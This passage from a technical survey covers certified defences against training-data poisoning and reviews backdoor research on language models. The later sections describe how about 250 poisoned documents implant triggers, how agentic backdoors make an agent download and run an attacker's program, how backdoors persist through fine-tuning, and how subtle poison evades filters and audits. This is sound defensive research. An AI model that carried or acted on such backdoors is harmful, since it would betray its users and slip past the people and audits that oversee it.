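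*The poison of dimensionality* recommends treating contributors as in federated learning, taking one gradient from each and combining the gradients with a robust rule. Security then depends on the share of contributors who are dishonest, not on how much data they send. But Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker may only need to create a user account, and Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that a single attacker can pose as many users. Limiting each account to one gradient therefore works only as well as the check that different accounts belong to different people.

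Publishers can help with this check by attaching a cryptographic signature to each document, which shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures prevent an attacker from impersonating a trusted publisher, but the attacker can still register a thousand new publishers unless registration costs money or requires an identity check. A signature also doesn't show that the content is true, and a trusted site's signed page may still contain a stranger's comment.

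### Partition and vote

A defender can also limit how much of the final system each example affects. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

The guarantee holds only if the program assigns each example to a part using nothing but the example itself. If it assigned examples in order of arrival, inserting one would move all the later ones to different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Training must also be repeatable, so they sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random choices in advance.

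Suppose 250 models vote, and class A beats class B by 151 to 99. Each vote that switches from A to B reduces the lead by two. After 25 switches, A still wins by 126 to 124. After 26, the vote is tied and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. The answer therefore stays the same after any 25 insertions or deletions, however extreme the examples are. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part and may insert it into another, so the guarantee covers only 12 alterations.

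This certificate needs no assumption about the shape of the loss, and it works for neural networks. But it covers one answer at a time, and the attacker may be able to change another answer where the vote is closer.

### The price of partitioning

More parts allow larger winning margins but leave each model less data to learn from. For at least half of the test images, the vote was certain to stay correct despite up to the number of insertions or deletions given in the last column of the table.

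| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The method works well on handwritten digits, where even a model trained on 20 images is often right. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 250 parts instead of 50 made the system less accurate and less secure, because weak models disagree more, which shrinks the voting margins. Nine insertions into a set of 50,000 images is also a very small attack.

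The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then share features learned from the full set of images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023) measured how splitting training data into parts, with one model for each, affected accuracy and computing time in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. They made each model narrower as the number of parts grew, so training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. Classifying 50,000 photographs took 119 seconds instead of 15,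 because all 16 models had to process each one.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing the number of parts by dividing the size of the data set by the number of examples one model needs to become accurate. If a good model needs 10,000 examples and the data set has a million, the defender can use about 100 parts.

Voting can also help against attacks larger than the certificate covers. With 16 parts, the certificate can cover at most eight changes. The researchers put a black patch on 32 photographs and relabelled them. The resulting backdoor worked 70% of the time against the single model and 23% of the time against the vote of 16 models. Each of the 16 was trained on only about two patched photographs, often too few to learn the trigger. With 384 patched photographs, the backdoor worked at least 97% of the time in both cases.

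### Better certificates from the same vote

Later methods get stronger guarantees from similar votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several training sets. *Run-Off Election* (2023) keeps the original models but adds a second round, in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning to networks of linked items, as long as each item is assigned to a part independently of the others. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partitioning to generated text.

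It is an open question how much better defences can get. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can withstand more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If so, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible.

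The standard certificate is cautious because it assumes that one poisoned example can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds which votes an attacker could change to alter the result with the fewest changed labels. If every model in the 151 to 99 vote could withstand two changed labels, an attacker would need to change at least 78 labels to force a tie, instead of 26.

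With this method, dividing the data into many parts looked much less useful. In one CIFAR-10 test, half of the correctly classified images withstood at least 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data had a stronger certificate than the vote. These results apply only to changed labels, and the calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The tests also used settings chosen to limit how closely a model fits its training labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that dividing the data may reduce the robustness such models already have.

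### Limits on when an attacker can act

An attacker who can easily create more accounts and examples may exceed any limit on their number, but backdating them is harder. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* therefore measures an attack by its earliness, the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned example to the last. It places no limit on the amount of poisoned data. It assumes that attackers cannot backdate their data, though they may delay an honest item by blocking it and posting it again later. If publication dates are unreliable, the defender can use the date on which their own program first collected each item.

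The defence takes a vote among models trained on data from different periods. Suppose the defender trains one new model a month on that month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. If an attack began eight months ago, the 16 oldest models are clean. If 13 of them predict class A and three predict class B, then A wins by 13 to 11 even if all eight poisoned models predict B. When all 24 models would agree on clean data, an attack that began up to 11 months ago cannot change the answer, but an attacker who began a year ago can control half of the votes.

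The period each model covers affects how well the defence works against short attacks. If each model trains on a single month, a month-long attack affects one vote. If each model trains on the latest 12 months, the same attack can affect 12 votes.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by having models sort 191,939 news headlines into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the answers was certain to withstand attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The vote was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which was right 54% of the time. Training also takes little compute, because the defender can reuse the old models and train only one new model each month.

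Relying on older data has the same drawback here as in the anomaly detector. Training a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month reduced its accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, because the subjects had changed. On travel, where the subjects had changed less, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%.

### Fewer trainable parameters

A defender can also limit which parts of the model the data can change. *The poison of dimensionality* argues that every additional trainable parameter gives an attacker another direction in which to push the model.

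The one-parameter learner with clipped gradients could resist a minority of attackers because all the honest examples pulled w back in the same direction. In a model with D parameters, honest gradients may point in many directions. If they are spread evenly, each has only about 1/√D of its length in any chosen direction, or 1% for 10,000 parameters. An attacker who can choose the inputs can point every poisoned gradient the same way, so one poisoned example can offset roughly 100 honest ones even after clipping.

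The paper proves that for linear and logistic regression with P poisoned and H honest examples, the attacker can almost always make training stop at any model they choose if

D ≥ 169 × (H/P)²

This holds when the program clips every gradient or replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. Collecting more honest data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

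The theorem requires honest inputs to be spread evenly in all directions, which is seldom true of real data. It also requires at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest examples, or about 150 billion at 1.7 million parameters. An attacker who can only change labels cannot choose the direction of the push, and the paper estimates that such attacks are √D times less harmful. The paper includes no proof for neural networks, but predicts that any similar threshold would be higher for them.

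Its experiments used much smaller data sets. In one, there were 5,000 honest examples, each with 5,000 inputs ranked by importance, and the defender trained a linear model on only the first d inputs. As d grew, the error first fell, because the model could represent more of the truth, and then rose, because the attacker had more directions to use. When the defence was the trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients were enough to seriously damage large models. The best model size shrank as the number of poisoned gradients grew.

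Classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images showed the same pattern when the attacker poisoned 1% or less of each batch. In all these tests the attacker supplied false gradients directly, which can do more harm than supplying poisoned data.

Many developers already train only a small part of a language model when they adapt it to a new task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original table of parameters and adds to it the product of two thin, trainable tables. At rank 8, adapting a table of 1,024 by 1,024 parameters means training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

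*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with training all the parameters of BERT-large, an older language model, on six yes-or-no tasks. LoRA resisted backdoors better on most tasks, by up to 30% on some, but lost more accuracy when the attacker flipped labels at random. Raising LoRA's rank made the model more robust to flipped labels and less robust to backdoors. The experiments used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA at low rank than for LoRA at high rank or full training, so the number of trainable parameters may not explain the whole difference.

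## Proving a bound on the attacker's reach

Clipping, filtering and training fewer parameters all restrict an attacker, but the defender still doesn't know how far the attacker could move a particular model. Computing a neural network's reachable set exactly is usually impractical, but a defender can compute a larger region that is certain to contain it. If every model in that region gives the same answer to a question, no attacker within the budget can change the answer.

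### Following intervals through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a way to compute such a region, called Abstract Gradient Training. Partition-and-vote certificates require many models, but this method analyses a single one. It keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each parameter, which are equal at the start, and does the following for every batch:

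1. It bounds the gradient of each honest example over all the parameter values in the current intervals.
2. It bounds the gradients that the attacker's examples could have.
3. It combines these to find the lowest and highest possible average gradient for each parameter.
4. It moves both ends of each interval by the worst possible step.

Training can proceed as usual if the attacker can change inputs or labels only by a limited amount. If the attacker can replace whole examples, the program has to clip each gradient so that no single example can have an unlimited effect.

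Suppose the toy learner averages the gradients of ten examples at each step, with x = 1 and η = 0.1. The honest labels are all 3, the program clips gradients at 2, and the attacker can replace one example per batch. Training starts at w = 2.

At w = 2, each honest gradient is −1. The attacker's gradient can be anything from −2 to 2, so the average lies between (−9 − 2)/10 = −1.1 and (−9 + 2)/10 = −0.7. Gradient descent subtracts a tenth of the average from w, so the new w is between 2.07 and 2.11.

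In the second step, w could be anywhere in that interval, so each honest gradient lies between −0.93 and −0.89. With the attacker's gradient included, the average gradient lies between −1.037 and −0.601. The lower end of the interval therefore rises by 0.060 to 2.130, and the upper end by 0.104 to 2.214.

If training stopped here, the prediction for x = 2 would lie between 4.26 and 4.43, so a decision that depended only on whether it was above 4 would be safe. For a classifier, an answer is safe if the lowest possible score of the chosen class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

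This guarantee is useful even if the defender's data are already poisoned. If the attacker replaced at most one example per batch, restoring the clean data also takes at most one replacement per batch, so the region contains the model that the clean data would have produced. If every model in the region gives the same answer, the clean model gives that answer too.

### Why the intervals widen

After two steps, the true range of w is 2.134 to 2.210, slightly narrower than the computed range. The honest examples pull w up more strongly when it is low, which brings its possible values closer together. The method does not account for this dependence on w. It moves the lower end of the interval by the weak pull that applies only at the upper end, and the upper end by the strong pull that applies only at the lower end.

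At each step, the honest data shrink the true width by 9%, and the attacker then adds 0.04. The computed width instead grows by 9% before the attacker adds the same 0.04, until clipping limits the growth.

| Steps | True width of the range | Computed width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 13.3 |

After 50 steps, the attacker can only bring w to values between 2.77 and 3.21. The computed interval runs from −3.7 to 9.6, which is a correct bound but so wide that it is nearly useless.

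Larger models make the problem worse because networks with several layers multiply uncertain numbers together. If ten numbers each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can be anything from 0.35 to 2.59. The method must do this once to bound the network's output and again to bound its gradients. Sosnin and colleagues also use a second technique that tracks how the output depends on the input instead of keeping only its lowest and highest values. It gave tighter bounds for deeper networks but sometimes looser ones for shallow, wide networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter bounds.

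The method also considers each parameter separately. The example that would do the most harm to one parameter may have little effect on another, and a real attacker has to choose which examples to poison. The calculation assumes the worst choice for every parameter at once, so the region includes many models that no attacker could produce.

### Certified results for small networks

Sosnin and colleagues trained small networks to predict household electricity use, mostly in batches of 10,000 examples. Deeper and wider networks had looser bounds, and a higher learning rate made the bounds loosen faster. Larger batches tightened the bounds because the same number of poisoned examples made up a smaller share of each batch. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the error bound was still informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every example.

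They also adapted a classifier of retinal scans to recognise a type of abnormality absent from its earlier training. They trained only the final layers, using batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed the new abnormality. The guaranteed accuracy remained above that of the original classifier until the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch, or 20% of those with the new abnormality. Beyond that, the defender could no longer be sure that the extra training had improved its accuracy.

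In an MNIST experiment with label-flipping attacks, the model was trained on 32 numbers per image. Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds, while a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees at every attack size. Abstract Gradient Training works particularly poorly on problems with many classes, because the usual loss for them produces very loose intervals.

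In all these tests the budget applies to each batch. A guarantee against 100 poisoned examples per batch also covers an attacker with 100 in the whole data set, since no batch can contain more than that. It doesn't automatically cover an attacker who poisons 1% of the data. Batches of 100 drawn at random will contain one poisoned example on average, but about 2% of them will contain four or more. In batches of 10,000 the average is 100, and a budget of 150 would almost always be enough. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot affect the order of the data, the starting parameters or the settings of the training program.

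### How much of the bound is real

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured how loose the intervals can be. They trained a ten-parameter model on 128 points for 14 updates to separate two crescent-shaped groups. The attacker could flip only one label, so the researchers could try every possible attack.

They also wrote the entire training process as one optimisation problem, whose variables included the attacker's choice of label and the parameters after every update. For each parameter, a solver looked for the lowest and highest final values consistent with all the equations. They compared this method with versions that needed less computation, some of which solved the problem in stages and passed only intervals from one stage to the next.

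| Calculation | Total width of the ten intervals | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals at every operation | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of all 14 updates | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact, one update at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15.2 hours |
| Exact, all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Each endpoint of the exact intervals was a parameter value that some label flip produced. The intervals that took the least computation were 22 times as wide in total, so most of their width came from imprecision in the calculation rather than from changes the attacker could cause. Even the exact intervals left some safe predictions uncertified, because they allow combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces.

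A certificate can fail even when no attack exists. In the retinal test, a change of only 0.009 to each pixel value of the images being classified brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with clean training data. Sosnin and colleagues call the model highly susceptible, but note that a tighter calculation might give a stronger guarantee. Demonstrating a vulnerability requires finding an attack that works. The attacker's true reach lies between what the best known attack achieves and the best proved bound.

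### Tighter bounds for each update

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) compromises between intervals and exact calculation. It solves each update exactly, including the model's predictions, the loss, the gradients and the change to the parameters. It then keeps only an interval for each parameter and starts the next update from those intervals.

This avoids the mistake in the one-parameter example, because the solver must use the same value of w throughout an update. With one parameter, the method would find the true range at every step. If the attack stopped, that range would shrink by a tenth per update, while ordinary intervals would keep growing. With many parameters, the method still discards information between updates about which parameter values occur together.

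In their main test, the data again formed two crescents. The attacker could move both coordinates of all 100 training points by up to a set amount. The learner was a network with about 100 parameters. The table gives the share of test points that the model was guaranteed to classify correctly. FullCert is an earlier interval method by the same three researchers.

| Largest change to a coordinate | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
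|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The extra precision made no difference against weak attackers but raised the guaranteed accuracy by about 10 percentage points against the strongest. In a test on breast cancer records with 30 measurements each, where the attacker could change each measurement by 0.01, MIBP-Cert guaranteed 51% accuracy and FullCert 38%.

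At the smallest attack size, MIBP-Cert took 19 seconds for each pass through the 100 points, while the interval methods took a few hundredths of a second. Its running time rises quickly with the size of the model. One pass took 0.75 seconds with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds with 152, so the method is far from practical for large networks.

Lorenz and colleagues can also describe the attacker's budget with logical rules instead of a single maximum change. In one test, they used a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had declined to answer questions about their mental health. They proved that 98.6% of the model's predictions would be the same whichever valid answers these people had given. When they instead allowed for people overrating their mental health by one level, the share was 91.5%. Such rules could also describe an attacker who can falsify only certain answers.

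### A bound for attacks that never end

Abstract Gradient Training covers adaptive attackers because its intervals include every choice the attacker could make at each step. But it follows one training run on known data, and its intervals tend to widen as the run gets longer. An online learner, by contrast, may keep updating for years on data nobody has seen yet.

Bose and colleagues therefore treat poisoning as a decision process that runs forever. At every step, the attacker sees the learner's state and picks a poisoned example from a fixed set. The learner receives this example with a fixed probability, and an honest one otherwise. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of some measure of harm, such as the squared error of an estimate.

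Nobody could check every strategy for such an attacker one by one. But the defender can choose any test function h, which assigns a number to each state, and use the following bound:

long-run average harm ≤ max over w and z of [harm(w) + expected h(next w) − h(w)]

Here z is the attacker's example, and the last two terms are the expected change in h over one update. If h is bounded, it can't keep rising or falling forever, so its long-run average change is zero. Adding this change to the harm therefore doesn't alter the long-run average harm. No single step can exceed the maximum on the right, so the average can't either. The defender only has to examine one step, whatever strategy the attacker follows.

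Every bounded test function gives a valid bound, but many are useless. If the test function h is zero everywhere, the bound is the greatest harm possible in any state. A good test function assigns high values to states from which the attacker can expect to do a lot of harm later.

### Estimating an average under attack

When x = 1, the toy learner estimates the average label, and it updates its estimate w to 0.9w + 0.1y after seeing a label y. Suppose honest labels average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, each example is poisoned with probability 10%, and the attacker's labels must lie between 0 and 10. The harm is the squared error, (w − 5)². With h = 0, the bound is 25, because w could be as low as 0 or as high as 10.

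Now let h be 10(w − 5)², and write d for w − 5. The attacker's worst choice is a label at the limit on the same side as w. Working out the expected change in h, and taking d to be positive, the expression to maximize becomes

−0.9d² + 0.9d + 0.34

Its maximum is 0.565, at d = 0.5, so no strategy can raise the average squared error above that. Replacing the factor 10 in h with 7.8 lowers the bound to 0.521, the lowest this kind of test function can give here.

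An attacker who always sends the label 10 causes an average squared error of 0.416. The harm from the best possible attack therefore lies between 0.416 and 0.521, and at most a fifth of the bound is due to looseness in the calculation.

Lowering the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the bound to 0.281, but no learning rate can bring it below 0.25. A lower rate reduces only the random variation around the learner's long-run average. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the labels, each 5 above the honest average, shifts that average by 0.5 at any learning rate, which contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the bound.

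Bose and colleagues also considered adding random noise to each update. In the toy example, noise with the same standard deviation as the honest labels raises the bound from 0.521 to 0.598, because it makes w vary more without weakening the attacker's push. Noise also raises the bound in their general formula. Yet they report that in a simulation that estimated averages of 20 numbers at once, training with noise chosen by their method significantly outperformed training without noise, a result their formula does not explain.

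### Using the bound to design a learner

A certificate can also help a defender choose the learner's settings before any attack. Bose and colleagues look for the settings that minimize

ordinary loss + K × certified harm

The ordinary loss is the learner's long-run loss on clean data. The weight K expresses how much the defender cares about the worst case.

In the toy example, this rule would favour a learning rate as close to zero as possible. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the ordinary squared error from 0.053 to 0.005, and the certified harm falls too. Both terms describe only the long run and assume that honest data never change, so they leave out how long the learner takes to reach a good estimate or adapt to a new one. A defender who expects real changes has to add a separate term for this delay.

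A penalty on large parameters has a clearer tradeoff. For the linear classifiers that Bose and colleagues studied, a penalty of strength σ keeps the length of the parameter vector below 1/σ if it starts below that value. A stronger penalty limits the attacker more, but it can also prevent the classifier from fitting legitimate data well.

The defender has to choose these settings before knowing what the data will look like. Bose and colleagues therefore suggest choosing settings that work well on average across similar tasks. To choose settings for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, they used other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They tried 25 combinations of learning rate and penalty, with attackers who supplied between 1% and 5% of the examples. They ran similar tests on pictures of clothing and small photographs. In each case, a pretrained network had reduced each image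 to 30 numbers.

They then tested the resulting classifiers with two attacks that used the current parameters to design a harmful example and a third that flipped labels. The loss under attack was consistently below the certified bound. That should be true of any correct bound, so the result doesn't show how much closer to the bound a better attack could push the loss.

Another experiment used human ratings of a chatbot's answers. Developers often train a reward model to predict such ratings, then use its predictions to train the chatbot, so dishonest raters could influence what the chatbot learns. For a simple linear reward model, some settings with high certified bounds also did badly under actual attacks, so the high bounds reflected a real weakness. Settings with lower bounds were more robust.

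These certificates assume a different attacker budget from the interval-based ones. The budget limits the attacker's average share of the data and which examples the attacker may use, but not the total number of poisoned examples. The certificates also require the defender to know the distribution of honest data or to use a clean sample in its place.

A bound on the average also allows brief periods of much greater harm. For example, the squared error averages 0.5 if the error is 5 for 2% of the time and zero otherwise. Such a bound would do little to reassure the operator of an anomaly detector, which an attacker may need to fool only once. The operator could instead define harm as 1 whenever the detector would accept a forbidden point and 0 otherwise. The certificate would then limit the share of time when the attack could succeed, but finding a useful test function for this measure might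 be harder.

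## Poisoning and its limits in large language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text. They found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed with model size. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share would have meant more documents and made poisoning harder as models grew.

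### About 250 documents at every size

The experiments covered pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers trained three models for every combination.

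The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which expresses how hard text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The models continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

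The backdoor also developed at a similar pace in all the models. After the same number of poisoned documents, the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both.

Earlier research on pretraining let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. The table compares that budget with 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each.

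| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

A defender who thought in shares would conclude that the largest model was about 22 times as hard to poison as the smallest.

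### Why the clean data do not dilute a backdoor

The threshold for target models exists because poisoned examples have to cancel the honest gradient. A backdoor has little honest gradient to cancel, because honest text almost never contains the trigger and so hardly affects what the model does after the trigger. Adding more honest text changes little. In the formula for logistic regression, the honest component would be close to zero, and so would the threshold. The formula is only an analogy for a neural network, but it fits the results.

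The attacker still needs enough updates for the model to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, however many examples each step contains.

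In fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time. A formula fitted to these results implies that a data set 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples, although the researchers warn that other formulas might fit as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number for a different backdoor and other models. Poisoning 90 (2%) of 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made the backdoor work over 90% of the time, even with 20,000 ordinary examples in the same training set.

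Smaller updates make the attack harder, but not in proportion. With 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate tested, 20 poisoned examples were enough to switch GPT-3.5's language more than 80% of the time. At a learning rate 16 times lower, the attacker needed 90 poisoned examples.

A fixed share is a better measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, because honest data then pull directly against the attack. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The relative rise, Δ, roughly followed

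Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the trained model changed smoothly with ε, a would normally be 2. The parameters would move in proportion to ε, and near the best model, where the loss is flat, the damage grows with the square of the displacement. The measured exponent was not a whole number.

Halder and colleagues explain this by considering data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A cap on each example's influence must be loose enough for the model to learn from those examples, but a looser cap also gives poisoned examples more influence. In a simplified model of this tradeoff, which they solved, halving the share of poison reduces the damage by about 60% if there is plenty of data per parameter, and by only about 34% otherwise. These figures are for one choice of how common extreme examples are. If damage were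 proportional to the square of the poison share, halving the share would reduce it by 75%.

### What later training removes

After pretraining, a chatbot goes through several more stages of training, usually on data the developer has chosen more carefully. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches, in ways they could not explain. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further reduction took much longer than the last.

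Training directly against the backdoor worked much faster. The researchers taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer in English even when the question was in German, and 2,000 examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5, 100 examples reduced it to below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a real developer might not. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

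Earlier evidence on whether the effects of poisoning survive later training was mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a study in which an attacker poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four aims. Three of the effects were still measurable after later training, but the fourth, a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, mostly disappeared. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor.

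Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through a complete training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained each on clean data to be an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

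The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Using a different style for the poisoned documents reduced the 92.7% to 3.2%. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger and did as well as clean models on standard tests.

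These results also limit what one can conclude from the figure of 250. Hu and colleagues tried the rare trigger with only 2,500 poisoned documents, which contained about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The backdoor survived all the later training but worked on just 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching model with about 500,000 poisoned documents. Each figure comes from a single training run. All the models had the same amount of pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered. It does suggest that a backdoor needs many more than 250 documents to work reliably if it has to survive further training and trigger a specific action.

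*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning weakens an existing backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 21%, 74% and 37% of the time, and subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed these figures.

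It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that they were, for both triggers. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they used poisoned text without a trigger to make models prefer one company over another. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both results may be right, because the two groups used models of different sizes and measured different behaviours.

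The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 planted comments to survive would have to try to plant them on about 190,000 web pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks like those Souly and colleagues used, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

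### Phantom Transfer

Planted gibberish is conspicuous, and a good filter might catch it. Draganov and colleagues tested whether filters could catch poison that looks like ordinary text. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 on versions of Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, aiming to make the models favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then asked each model 50 questions about its favourites and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

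The researchers tried 11 ways of treating the data before training. One removed 10% of the examples at random, for comparison. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model to judge the examples. In each pair, one version had no information beyond the possibility of an attack, while the other had the target and either a full description of the attack method or clean data to compare with. Another treatment used a language model to paraphrase every answer. Four looked for statistical outliers in numerical summaries of the examples, and the last used a classifier trained on real poisoned examples.

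The word-frequency filters and the judges never flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, similar to their rate for clean ones. Judges of the same kind had caught every poisoned example in five older attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the treated data.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Judge that knew the attack | Classifier trained on poison | Every answer paraphrased |
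|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

No treatment stopped all four attacks. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but in this model it more than halved the success rate for three of the four targets. Paraphrasing had less effect on GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time, compared with 80% after random removal.

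An automated audit of the finished models, in which one language model interrogates another, gave the poisoned models much the same scores as a clean one. Asking the models directly about their preferences worked better. A judge found something odd in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of the tests of the clean model. The researchers then built a version whose preference appeared mainly when the user mentioned a particular subject, and direct questions were much less likely to expose that preference.

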